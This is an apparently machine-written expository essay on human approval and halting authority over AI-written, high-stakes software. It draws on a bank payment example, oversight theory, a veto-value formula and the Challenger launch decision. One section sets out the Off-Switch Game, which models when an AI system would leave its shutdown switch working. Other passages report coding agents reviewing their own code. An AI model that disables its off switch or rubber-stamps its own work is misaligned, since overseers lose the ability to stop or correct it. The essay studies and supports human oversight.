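# Human approval of high-stakes software and the authority to halt its release

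## How software is released, and where a person can stand in the process

Human approval of software means that a change to a program takes effect only after a named person accepts it. Banks, hospitals and software companies relied on it long before AI, to catch mistakes and to keep any one employee from altering a critical system alone. It has become more important with the *coding agent*, an AI system that writes, tests and changes software by itself and may also run commands or put the result into use. When an agent writes a change, the approver may be the first person to look at it. Many laws and company policies therefore call for a "human in the loop". A common reply is that such a rule protects people only if the human holds *halting authority*, the recognised power to refuse a release or stop software that is already running, unless a named process overrides the decision.

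The issue matters most for *high-stakes software*, meaning software whose failure can cause death, injury, large financial loss, loss of rights or the breakdown of an essential service. Examples include the code in an infusion pump, a program that decides who receives a disability benefit, and a program that moves money between accounts. The term applies to the software as a whole, so even correcting a spelling mistake on the pump's help screen is a change to high-stakes software. Organisations therefore sort changes into tiers and ask for a person's approval only in some of them.

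### How much of the code AI writes

AI writes most of the new code at the large AI companies. As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. It regards the figure as conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remainder includes auto-generated lines that no person typed either. In *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn.

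Elsewhere the share of AI-generated code is lower and harder to determine, and nobody has measured it across the whole industry. Reock (2026), in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, reported an average of 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier. These figures are based on developers' estimates of their own share, collected from more than 500 organisations by DX, the software-analytics company where Reock works. Declared AI involvement is rarer still in the open-source packages on which much other software depends. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found it in 5.32% of code changes across 5,682 repositories in July 2026, up from 0.48% the previous August. That count omits contributors who used AI without disclosing it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) noted that a similar set of figures cannot be averaged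 into one because their populations and definitions differ.

Writing code is also separate from getting it to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data from more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that successive AI tools raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Part of this gap arises in human review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted coding agents.

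### One change at a bank

Suppose a bank runs a service that authorises transfers. When a customer sends money, the service looks up the account balance in a second system, compares it with the amount, and accepts or declines the transfer. The second system is sometimes slow, which makes the transfer fail with an error message. Customers complain, and a product manager files a request for fewer failed transfers. The setting is realistic enough, since Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had put Claude into production at JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs and Citi, though its work there may not include writing payment code.

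An engineer gives the request to a coding agent, which finds the code that runs when the service times out and edits it. The service now tries again, and if the balance still does not arrive, it uses the last balance it received. This reduces failures, but a customer who has just emptied an account can now send the same money a second time when the system is slow.

The agent then runs the automated tests, which are small programs that feed the service known inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The old tests pass because none of them covers an out-of-date balance. The new tests, which the agent wrote to check that a transfer goes through when the balance system is slow, also pass. They miss the fault because they only check that the code does what the agent intended, and the intention itself is wrong.

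Next the agent opens a *pull request*, a request to add its change to the shared code, which shows the old and new lines side by side. At this bank the pull request is an *approval gate*, a point that a change cannot pass until a named person or an automated check accepts it. A reviewer reads forty changed lines, and the dangerous one looks like an ordinary precaution against a slow network. To reject it, the reviewer has to know that the stored balance may be wrong and judge that a failed transfer is better than an incorrect one.

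The reviewer approves, and the change merges into the main copy of the code, from which the bank builds every later version. *Deployment* puts the new code on the machines that serve customers, and *release* lets the code affect those customers. The bank can separate the two steps by deploying the code with the new behaviour switched off. Here it later turns the behaviour on for 1% of customers, watches for an hour, and then releases it to everyone. An on-call engineer monitors error rates and complaints, and can order a *rollback*, a return to the earlier version.

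Somebody can stop the change at almost every step, though a late stop prevents less than an early one.

| Step | Who can stop the change, and how | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The engineer withholds the task or interrupts the agent | Nothing, if the agent has no access to live systems |
| Automated tests | A failed test blocks the change; an engineer with the right permissions may waive it | Nothing outside the test environment |
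| Code review | The reviewer withholds approval or asks for a different design | Nothing outside the test environment |
| Merge | The owner of the service blocks or reverses it | Colleagues may have started to build on the new code |
| Deployment and release to 1% | The release manager declines to begin, or ends the trial | Once the trial starts, some customers' transfers run under the new rule |
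| Full release | The release manager declines to go beyond 1% | Bad transfers may have occurred in the trial group |
| Monitoring and rollback | The on-call engineer switches the new behaviour off, restores the old version or halts the service | Money may have left the bank |

Releasing to a few customers first limits the damage, but it can also hide a rare fault. Say the service handles 60,000 transfers an hour and the new code wrongly accepts one in a thousand. The trial group makes 600 transfers an hour, so the bank should expect 0.6 bad ones, and the chance of seeing none in the first hour is about 55%. Slow spells come in clusters, which makes a clean first hour even more likely. After full release, the same fault produces about 60 bad transfers an hour. If an on-call engineer needs thirty minutes to notice the pattern, understand it and act, about thirty bad transfers will already have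 gone through.

In real companies, the reviewer need not be a person. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Google stated that engineers approve its AI-generated code but did not describe what they do before approving it. People can approve code without reading it closely. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), customers told the company that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads".

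A company can also strengthen the other steps. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response to the increase in merged changes as AI sped up development. A music service can recover from most mistakes that way, but a fast rollback helps a bank less because restoring the old code doesn't return money that has already been transferred.

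### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe these positions in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human *in the loop* approves each action before it happens, as the bank's reviewer and release manager do. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene, as the on-call engineer does. A human *over the loop* sets goals and limits in advance. At the bank, a risk officer might rule that no agent may edit the transfer limits, or that every change to authorisation must go to 1% of customers first.

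Terms for a person's place in the process vary. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe a human "above" the loop, with tiered escalation as an example, and a human after the loop. They also warn against reading much into the first term. Some systems include a person only as a formality, and their designers never meant that person's judgement to change the outcome. Manheim and Homewood call the result a "veneer" of human oversight. A useful name for it is *nominal approval*, meaning approval by a person who in practice lacks the power, knowledge or time to refuse. An organisation chart does not distinguish nominal approvers from real ones.

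### Control and oversight

Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood distinguish them by timing and level. Control happens before or during operation, at the technical and day-to-day level, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterward, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. They borrow a definition of control from management research: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". The authority to halt a release is control in this sense. A committee that reads a quarterly list of released changes exercises oversight, however senior its members, because every change on the list is already running.

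Oversight and control overlap in places. Oversight can be preventive, as when testers attack a system before launch to find its weaknesses, but it prevents harm only if somebody then uses a control. The on-call engineer oversees the software when watching the graphs and controls it when switching the new behaviour off. Manheim and Homewood also describe a factory line with a quality inspector at the end, which can be seen as a machine plus a person who oversees it, or as a single system with a person in the loop. Code review can also be seen either way, since it happens after the agent's work but before any customer is exposed to it. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, and ask organisations to document which method addresses which risk and how that method could fail.

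The value of review after the fact depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that misses a fraud in real time but may still catch it early enough to reverse the transaction. In the case of the out-of-date balance, this works only while the bank can still recall the money.

For code, they argue that tests or formal guarantees can check AI-written changes to complex systems, but that real-time oversight of the changes "is not meaningful", because even a system's developers often do not understand what a change will affect. An approval gate solves the problem of speed, since the change waits for the reviewer, but it does not help the reviewer understand the change. That lack of understanding may be growing. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's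 coding agent, and the team that maintains it says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This is probably less risky for a coding tool than for a payment service.

### Releases, strikes and decisions about one person

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, traces the phrase *meaningful human control* to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Article 36 asked for enough information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Government experts at the United Nations adopted the phrase, but the US Department of Defense preferred "appropriate human judgment", and the disagreement stalled work on what the idea requires in practice.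 Philosophers have since defined meaningful human control more precisely, requiring that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its behaviour trace back to a person who understands it.

Trabucco opens with an imagined drone strike. The drone predicts that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to fire. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The drone was designed to fire unless the operator refused in time. A software gate, by contrast, normally keeps out any change that nobody has approved. Most releases can also wait an hour or a week; urgent security repairs are the main exception. A release approver is therefore better placed to refuse than the drone's operator.

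The judgement itself is harder in other ways. The operator has one target to assess. An official who reviews a refused loan has one file, and an applicant who can supply missing facts and appeal. The bank's reviewer has to assess a rule that will apply to future cases, without a customer or transfer to examine. If the rule is wrong, it will produce the same error for everyone who meets its conditions until somebody notices.

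Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that control over a weapon is spread across designers, commanders and operators, and that the operator, whom public debate treats as the final safeguard, may have the least control. Approving a software release resembles the commander's decision more than the operator's, because it allows a system to act within set limits without further permission. That is a reason to have a person make the decision. But a commander depends on what designers and testers report, and the bank's reviewer depends on forty changed lines and a set of passing tests, some of them written by the agent whose work is under review. A reviewer who cannot see the fault in that material, or who sees it but cannot enforce a refusal, does not make the release safer.

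## Why oversight is said to require the power to refuse

The case for giving an approver real authority begins with the purpose of approval. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take that purpose to be the reduction of risk, which is also the aim that the European Union's AI Act sets for human oversight of high-risk systems. The argument then runs as follows:

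1. A company asks a person to approve changes so that fewer harmful ones reach users.
2. Approval has this effect only if it keeps back or alters some changes that would otherwise have gone out as they were.
3. It can do that only if the outcome depends on the approver's answer.
4. The outcome depends on the answer only if a refusal stands.
5. A company that asks for approval but does not let refusals stand therefore gains no protection by asking.

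The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because people can change an outcome without any authority. A reviewer at the bank without the power to block the transfer change could still write "this balance may be out of date", and a sensible engineer would fix it. Engineers may also take more care when they know that a colleague will read their work. Authority matters when the people who receive advice are unwilling to act on it, perhaps because they disagree or have a deadline to meet. So the argument holds in a weaker form, in which protection without halting authority depends on the goodwill of the people who want the release. The argument also makes the power to refuse necessary for protection, but does not establish what else a reviewer needs.

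### Tracking and tracing

A philosophical version of the argument comes from the theory of moral responsibility. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended both tests to systems that combine people and machines. They argued that having a person in the loop is not enough for control, since that person may lack the information or the options to affect what matters.

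Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example of failure, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It was right on its usual pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

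The bank's new code has the same defect, because it sometimes relies on a stored balance instead of the money in the account. The two usually agree, but they can differ just after a customer empties an account, when the check is most needed.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets the condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen at the bank if the engineer knows that stored balances go out of date but regards the release as the reviewer's decision,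 and the reviewer accepts responsibility for it without knowing about the balances.

Neither condition mentions a veto. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control does not always require a human decision close to the event. They accept that commanders could in principle keep control of a weapon by planning its use properly, without approving each attack, though they doubt that present procedures and training are good enough. By the same reasoning, a risk officer might keep control of software by setting limits in advance.

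The argument for a power to refuse applies when an organisation relies on a reviewer to bring human reasons into the process. If the reviewer has a good reason against a release and it goes ahead anyway, the process has not responded to that reason. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give the example of a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion. The physician must be able to change the conclusion, and the system must then act on the changed result.

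Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also place a duty on the person in the loop. A pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow the pilot to avoid a collision, and designers should make that check possible. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should find out before taking the job whether a refusal would stop the release. A pilot who skips the check may be to blame for a later accident, even if by then nothing could have prevented it. But a pilot also relies on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed, responsibility traces back to them.

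Meaningful human control does not guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage is in control of it, and therefore culpable. A bank that knowingly releases software that applies an unfair charge is in control in the same sense.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues turn these ideas into a test for an individual overseer. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions. The bank's approval process could fail on any of them.

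| Condition | What it requires | Approval at the bank without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The reviewer rejects the change, and the release software merges it at midnight anyway |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and about how to avert it | The reviewer reads all forty lines but does not know that a stored balance can be out of date |
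| Self-control | The person can choose any available course of action and carry it out | The reviewer knows about stored balances but is too exhausted after a double shift to concentrate, and approves |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due | The reviewer sees the fault and approves because a bonus depends on the launch date |

Only the first of these failures comes from a lack of authority. In the other three, the reviewer has the power to stop the release, but the faulty code still goes out.

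Sterz and colleagues also make causal power, epistemic access and self-control the conditions for moral responsibility. They summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, a reviewer whose rejection has no effect is not morally responsible for the release, even if the record shows that they approved it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of oversight. This makes the test flexible, but a company could also use the vagueness to set a low standard.

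Some working conditions affect several parts of the test. Time pressure can limit what a reviewer learns and, in extreme cases, remove the power to act, as when the option to override appears for only a split second. A duty to explain decisions can make reviewers more attentive, but it can also discourage them from intervening if they have to file a report every time they overrule the system.

Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to influence a system *pseudo-options*, such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention in a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production line for no reason. If the bank's "reject" button records an objection but the change goes ahead anyway, the button is a pseudo-option. If the button does block the change but pressing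 it means a missed launch and an unpleasant meeting, the option is real and the reviewer has causal power, though these consequences may make the reviewer less willing to press it. The first problem lies in the release process and the second in how the company treats people who refuse, so they need different remedies.

### What a veto is worth

A simple formula can show how much depends on each of these conditions. It compares a company that reviews every change with one that ships everything. Suppose that a change is harmful with probability *p* and that a harmful change costs *H*. The reviewer refuses a harmful change with probability *d*, so review prevents an average loss of *pdH* per change. The reviewer also refuses a harmless change with probability *f*, which costs the company a benefit *B*. The average cost of these mistakes is (1 − *p*)*fB*. Both effects occur only when the refusal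 stands, which has probability *u*. The company pays the cost of review, *c*, in every case. The value of the veto per change is therefore:

*V* = *u*[*pdH* − (1 − *p*)*fB*] − *c*

Causal power enters through *u*. Knowledge and self-control mainly affect *d* and *f*, and so do the reviewer's intentions.

The figures in this example of the bank are invented. One change in a thousand is harmful (*p* = 0.001) and causes a loss of $2,000,000. A wrong refusal costs $1,000 and a review costs $100. The reviewer refuses 60% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. If refusals always stand, review prevents an average loss of $1,200 per change and costs about $50 in wrong refusals and $100 for the review itself, so *V* is about $1,050. If refusals never stand, *V* is minus $100, because the bank still pays for the review but it prevents no losses.

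Between these extremes, review breaks even once about 9% of refusals stand. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful changes, *V* falls to about $122 even when every refusal stands, and review breaks even only once 45% of refusals stand. The share of faults that reviewers catch in practice therefore matters as much as their authority.

The same figures show why managers might be tempted to overrule a good reviewer. Out of 10,000 changes, the reviewer refuses six of the ten harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. The six correct refusals save $12 million and the mistaken ones cost about $500,000, so the average refusal is worth nearly $23,000. But only one refusal in 84 prevents any harm, so a manager who looks into refusals one at a time will find that nearly all of them were mistaken.

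The formula uses the same *u* for correct and mistaken refusals. With these figures, a perfect override process, which would reverse only the mistaken refusals, would add just $50 per change. A process that reversed half of all refusals at random would cut the value of review from $1,050 to $475. These results favour letting refusals stand by default, though the case for that default would be weaker if mistaken refusals cost more. Blocking an urgent security repair, for instance, could cost far more than $1,000.

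### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the value of a human "no" from the machine's side, by analyzing when a robot designed to serve a person's interests would do better to leave its off switch working. In the model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human's answer. The human knows what the action is worth, while the robot has only an estimate. If the robot acts at once, the payoff is the same whether the human would have said "yes" or "no". The bank's reviewer is in the same position when refusals are always overridden.

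The value of waiting for the human's decision is the expected result when the human decides, minus the expected result of always acting or always stopping, whichever is better. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the better fixed policy. It is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate leaves some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad, because the human will allow a good action and stop a bad one. If the human's answers are unrelated to the action's value, waiting never beats the better fixed policy, so the off switch provides no benefit.

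If the only possible outcomes are a gain of *B* or a loss of *H*, and always shipping beats always refusing, this calculation gives the expression inside the brackets of the veto formula. The bank's figures may not meet the second condition. Each unreviewed change brings an average benefit of $999 and an average loss of $2,000, so if a harmless change is worth only $1,000, the bank would do better to ship nothing. Compared with shipping nothing, the good reviewer is worth about $49 per change, instead of the $1,050 found by comparison with shipping everything, and the weak reviewer leaves the bank $879 worse off. Comparing review with shipping everything can also make a useless reviewer look valuable. One who refused changes by tossing a coin would seem to be worth about $400 per change, because half of the changes, which lose money on average, would not ship.

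However, a bank cannot stop changing its software for long, and a mistaken refusal usually only delays a change. The $1,000 is then the cost of the delay, and the change itself may be worth much more. If a harmless change is worth more than about $2,000, shipping everything is better than shipping nothing, and the estimate of $1,050 still holds. For a minor improvement to a dangerous system, the better comparison is with leaving the system unchanged.

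Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allowed for human error. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They describe the robot's estimate as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and derive the value of waiting, Δ, as:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to permit an action as its value rises, E[*π*′] is the average of that rate, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more valuable when the robot is less certain and when the human's answers depend more strongly on the action's value. It is less valuable when the robot has strong grounds for one choice and the human often overrules it. If people are on average no more likely to permit good actions than bad ones, waiting cannot be worthwhile.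 *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) later reached a similar conclusion, that when the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

The model supports giving a reviewer the power to refuse only if the reviewer has some judgement and the change's effects are in real doubt. It also assumes that the human is the only source of information about whether the action is good. Software companies have other sources, including automated tests and trial releases, so *p* should be the chance of harm in a change that has already passed those checks. With the bank's figures and the good reviewer, review costs more than it saves once fewer than about one change in 8,000 is harmful. People who want to replace reviewers with better tests can accept the whole argument and still claim that, for many kinds of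 change, *p* is already that low or soon will be.

### The charge that oversight legitimises flawed systems

In the argument so far, *p* is the same whether or not a reviewer is present. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022, gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight does harm because it makes flawed algorithms acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Sterz and colleagues discuss his work as a leading criticism.

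At the bank, this would happen if managers cut back on testing or let the agent work on riskier code because "a person approves everything". The veto formula does not capture this harm, since the resulting rise in *p* makes the reviewer look more useful. Suppose *p* rises from one harmful change in a thousand to three. With the good reviewer and refusals that stand, the formula gives a value of about $3,450 per change. But customers are worse off, because the average loss per change from harmful ones that get through is now $2,400, compared with $2,000 when the bank had no reviewer and took more care.

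Ignoring the resources spent on review and the effects of wrong refusals, review reduces harm only if *p* rises by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *ud*). That factor is 2.5 for the good reviewer with full authority. For the weak reviewer it is about 1.16, so a 16% increase in harmful changes would cancel the benefit. If refusals never stand, any increase leaves the public less safe than having no reviewer. Nominal approval can therefore increase harm, which is a stronger conclusion than that of the original argument.

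One reply is that people do sometimes catch a machine's errors. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and cite studies in which human operators did so. They also describe a promising design in which a classifier proposes a set of possible answers. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks this combination is more accurate than letting the person choose freely. These results show that oversight can work when designers build the task around what people do well, but not that it works wherever a policy requires it.

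Green proposes to shift the emphasis from individual overseers to institutions, and to require evidence that people can do the job before anyone relies on them. That would deal with the rise in *p*, because somebody would have to justify the system before anyone could use the reviewer's presence to excuse it. But the institution would still need the power to refuse, because if it could examine a proposed system but not turn it down, it would be in the same position as the reviewer whose button does not work. Green's criticism is therefore more about who should hold the power, and at what stage, than about whether anyone should.

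### Blame without control

A further objection is that the reviewer may be blamed when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrowed the term for the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

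One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and let water drain from the system. The control room had no direct display of the water level that mattered, and operators relied on a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, but early news reports focused on human error. The presidential commission also found systemic problems, yet it stated in its report that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

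The case supports Elish's point about blame, but it complicates the demand for authority. The operators had the power to override the automatic system and used it, but they lacked accurate information, and their intervention made the accident worse. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power without epistemic access. Refusing a software release is usually less dangerous than switching off a pump, because the old version keeps running. Someone with the authority to halt software already in use is in a position more like the operators'.

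Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, examine how law puts people in this position. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker falls into it by adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, expecting to combine the strengths of both, and overlooking the new kinds of failure that arise when people and machines affect each other. Crootof and colleagues write that regulators often deploy people "sloppily", in ways that set up both the person and the wider system to fail. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies such failures, notes that many are outside the human's control, and warns lawmakers against scapegoating.

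Crootof and colleagues also raise a problem for the first step of the argument, which assumes that a company asks for approval in order to reduce harm. They list nine kinds of role that a human in the loop might play, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, preserving the dignity of the people it affects, slowing the process down and being someone to hold accountable. Some of these roles need no veto. A reviewer whose only task is to add a day's delay may give others time to find a fault. A reviewer who is there only to be accountable may suit the company without having any power, so a company could create a moral crumple zone deliberately. Crootof and colleagues therefore ask policymakers to state which role they have in mind and to regulate the whole system of people and machines, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

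Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. A company can meet this requirement by giving the reviewer more power or less blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that blaming people who lacked the relevant control is unfair and may also fail in court. On these views, which defend human control, the crumple zone is an abuse of oversight, and giving the reviewer real authority is part of the remedy.

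But authority can also make the abuse easier to hide. If the bank's reviewer had no power to refuse, an investigator might notice and look for whoever had it. If the reviewer can refuse, the approval looks like a free decision, even if nobody could have found the fault from forty lines and a set of passing tests. Giving someone the power to refuse without the knowledge to use it may shift more blame to them and prevent no harm.

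### An experiment on choice and responsibility

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the feeling of responsibility depends on having a choice. The study recruited 280 volunteers online to oversee a simulated delivery drone, and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

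A simulated AI system greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

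People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. The overall difference between groups was highly significant (H = 98.87, p < .001), but the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The groups also differed in how much they felt they had caused the crash and understood the situation, but their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

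Restricting people to one action also made their decisions faster and more often correct than those of any other group, while people with two options did no better than people with six. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether a rule should require a human who adds nothing to safety and has no meaningful choice. They also suggest that designers can remove bad options without weakening the sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains.

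The group with one action partly resembles a reviewer who can only approve or refuse. Rejecting every action could not save the drone, whereas refusing a harmful change at an approval gate prevents the harm, provided the refusal stands. Faas and colleagues regard rejecting every action as a pseudo-option, and participants rarely used it. The counts for the four groups add up to 50 rejections in about 2,800 decisions, although the discussion gives 44. The participants were also not trained overseers, and nothing real was at stake.

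In the final round, none of the available actions could have prevented the crash, so participants with two, four or six options had no more power over the outcome than those with one. They still felt more responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to supply pseudo-choices, and their data suggest that an overseer given such choices may sincerely accept the blame for an outcome that none of them could have changed. A reviewer's feeling of being in charge is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer can halt a release. A company can learn more by checking what happened to the changes that its reviewers refused.

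## Who can refuse a release, and what makes the refusal hold

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. Within a few hours, by about 11 p.m., their own managers had reversed the advice. The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, questioned the people involved and reconstructed the evening almost hour by hour. Its findings are useful for software because the launch decision resembled a release decision in which several people must agree before something irreversible goes ahead, and some of them object.

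### How Challenger's engineers lost their refusal

The engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas inside each booster's joints, because cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to close a gap. On a launch a year earlier, when the seals were at 53°F, more gas had escaped past the first seal than on any other flight. The forecast for this launch was 26°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F. The evidence was mixed, since gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, said he could not put a number on the risk.

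The refusal held at first. Thiokol's booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, told NASA that he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior official at the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol in effect had a veto, which NASA never overruled. Thiokol's own managers gave it up after a private discussion in which, according to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Near the end, a senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend the launch.

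Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had moved. In earlier reviews Thiokol had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Brian Russell, then a manager at Thiokol, recalled in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that the engineers could say the risk had risen significantly, but NASA wanted them to show that the seals would fail.

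In the earlier example of the bank, a harmful change costs $2,000,000 and a mistaken refusal costs $1,000. If a reviewer thinks a change is harmful with probability *q*, refusing it costs less on average than shipping it when *q* × 2,000,000 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 1,000, which is true whenever *q* is above about 1 in 2,000. A manager who demands proof of harm sets a far higher threshold, with *q* close to 1. A reviewer who has to meet that burden must predict a bad transfer before it happens. If the burden is instead on the people who want to ship, the reviewer only has to ask what happens when the stored balance is out of date, and the engineer has to find out.

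The people with the final say over Challenger's launch never heard about the refusal. NASA's reviews went up through four levels, from the contractors to the associate administrator for space flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, treated the dispute as a matter for their own level and did not pass it on. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

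An existing rule had failed in the same way. In July 1985, after finding erosion in a booster seal, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. Mulloy, the manager responsible for supplying the boosters, waived it himself for six flights in a row. Neither the launch director nor the two senior levels of management knew about the constraint or the waivers. The Commission found that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider such waivers.

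NASA asked Thiokol to put its final recommendation in writing, and Kilminster faxed a signed page, but this record made matters worse. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre, learned before the launch that some people at Thiokol had objected. He testified that he did not pass this on because he had seen Kilminster's signed document. A record of an override therefore needs to include the objection and reach someone accountable for the result.

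Protection from retaliation would probably not have been enough. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled "cold stares" from the managers and a feeling that further argument was fruitless. He also told the Commission that he accepted management's right to decide. When the call with NASA resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation to launch, and nobody answered. Thiokol as a company was also under pressure, and the Commission concluded that its managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. An engineer in Boisjoly's place needs both job security and a way to reach someone outside the chain of people who want the launch.

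### Independence after Columbia

In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

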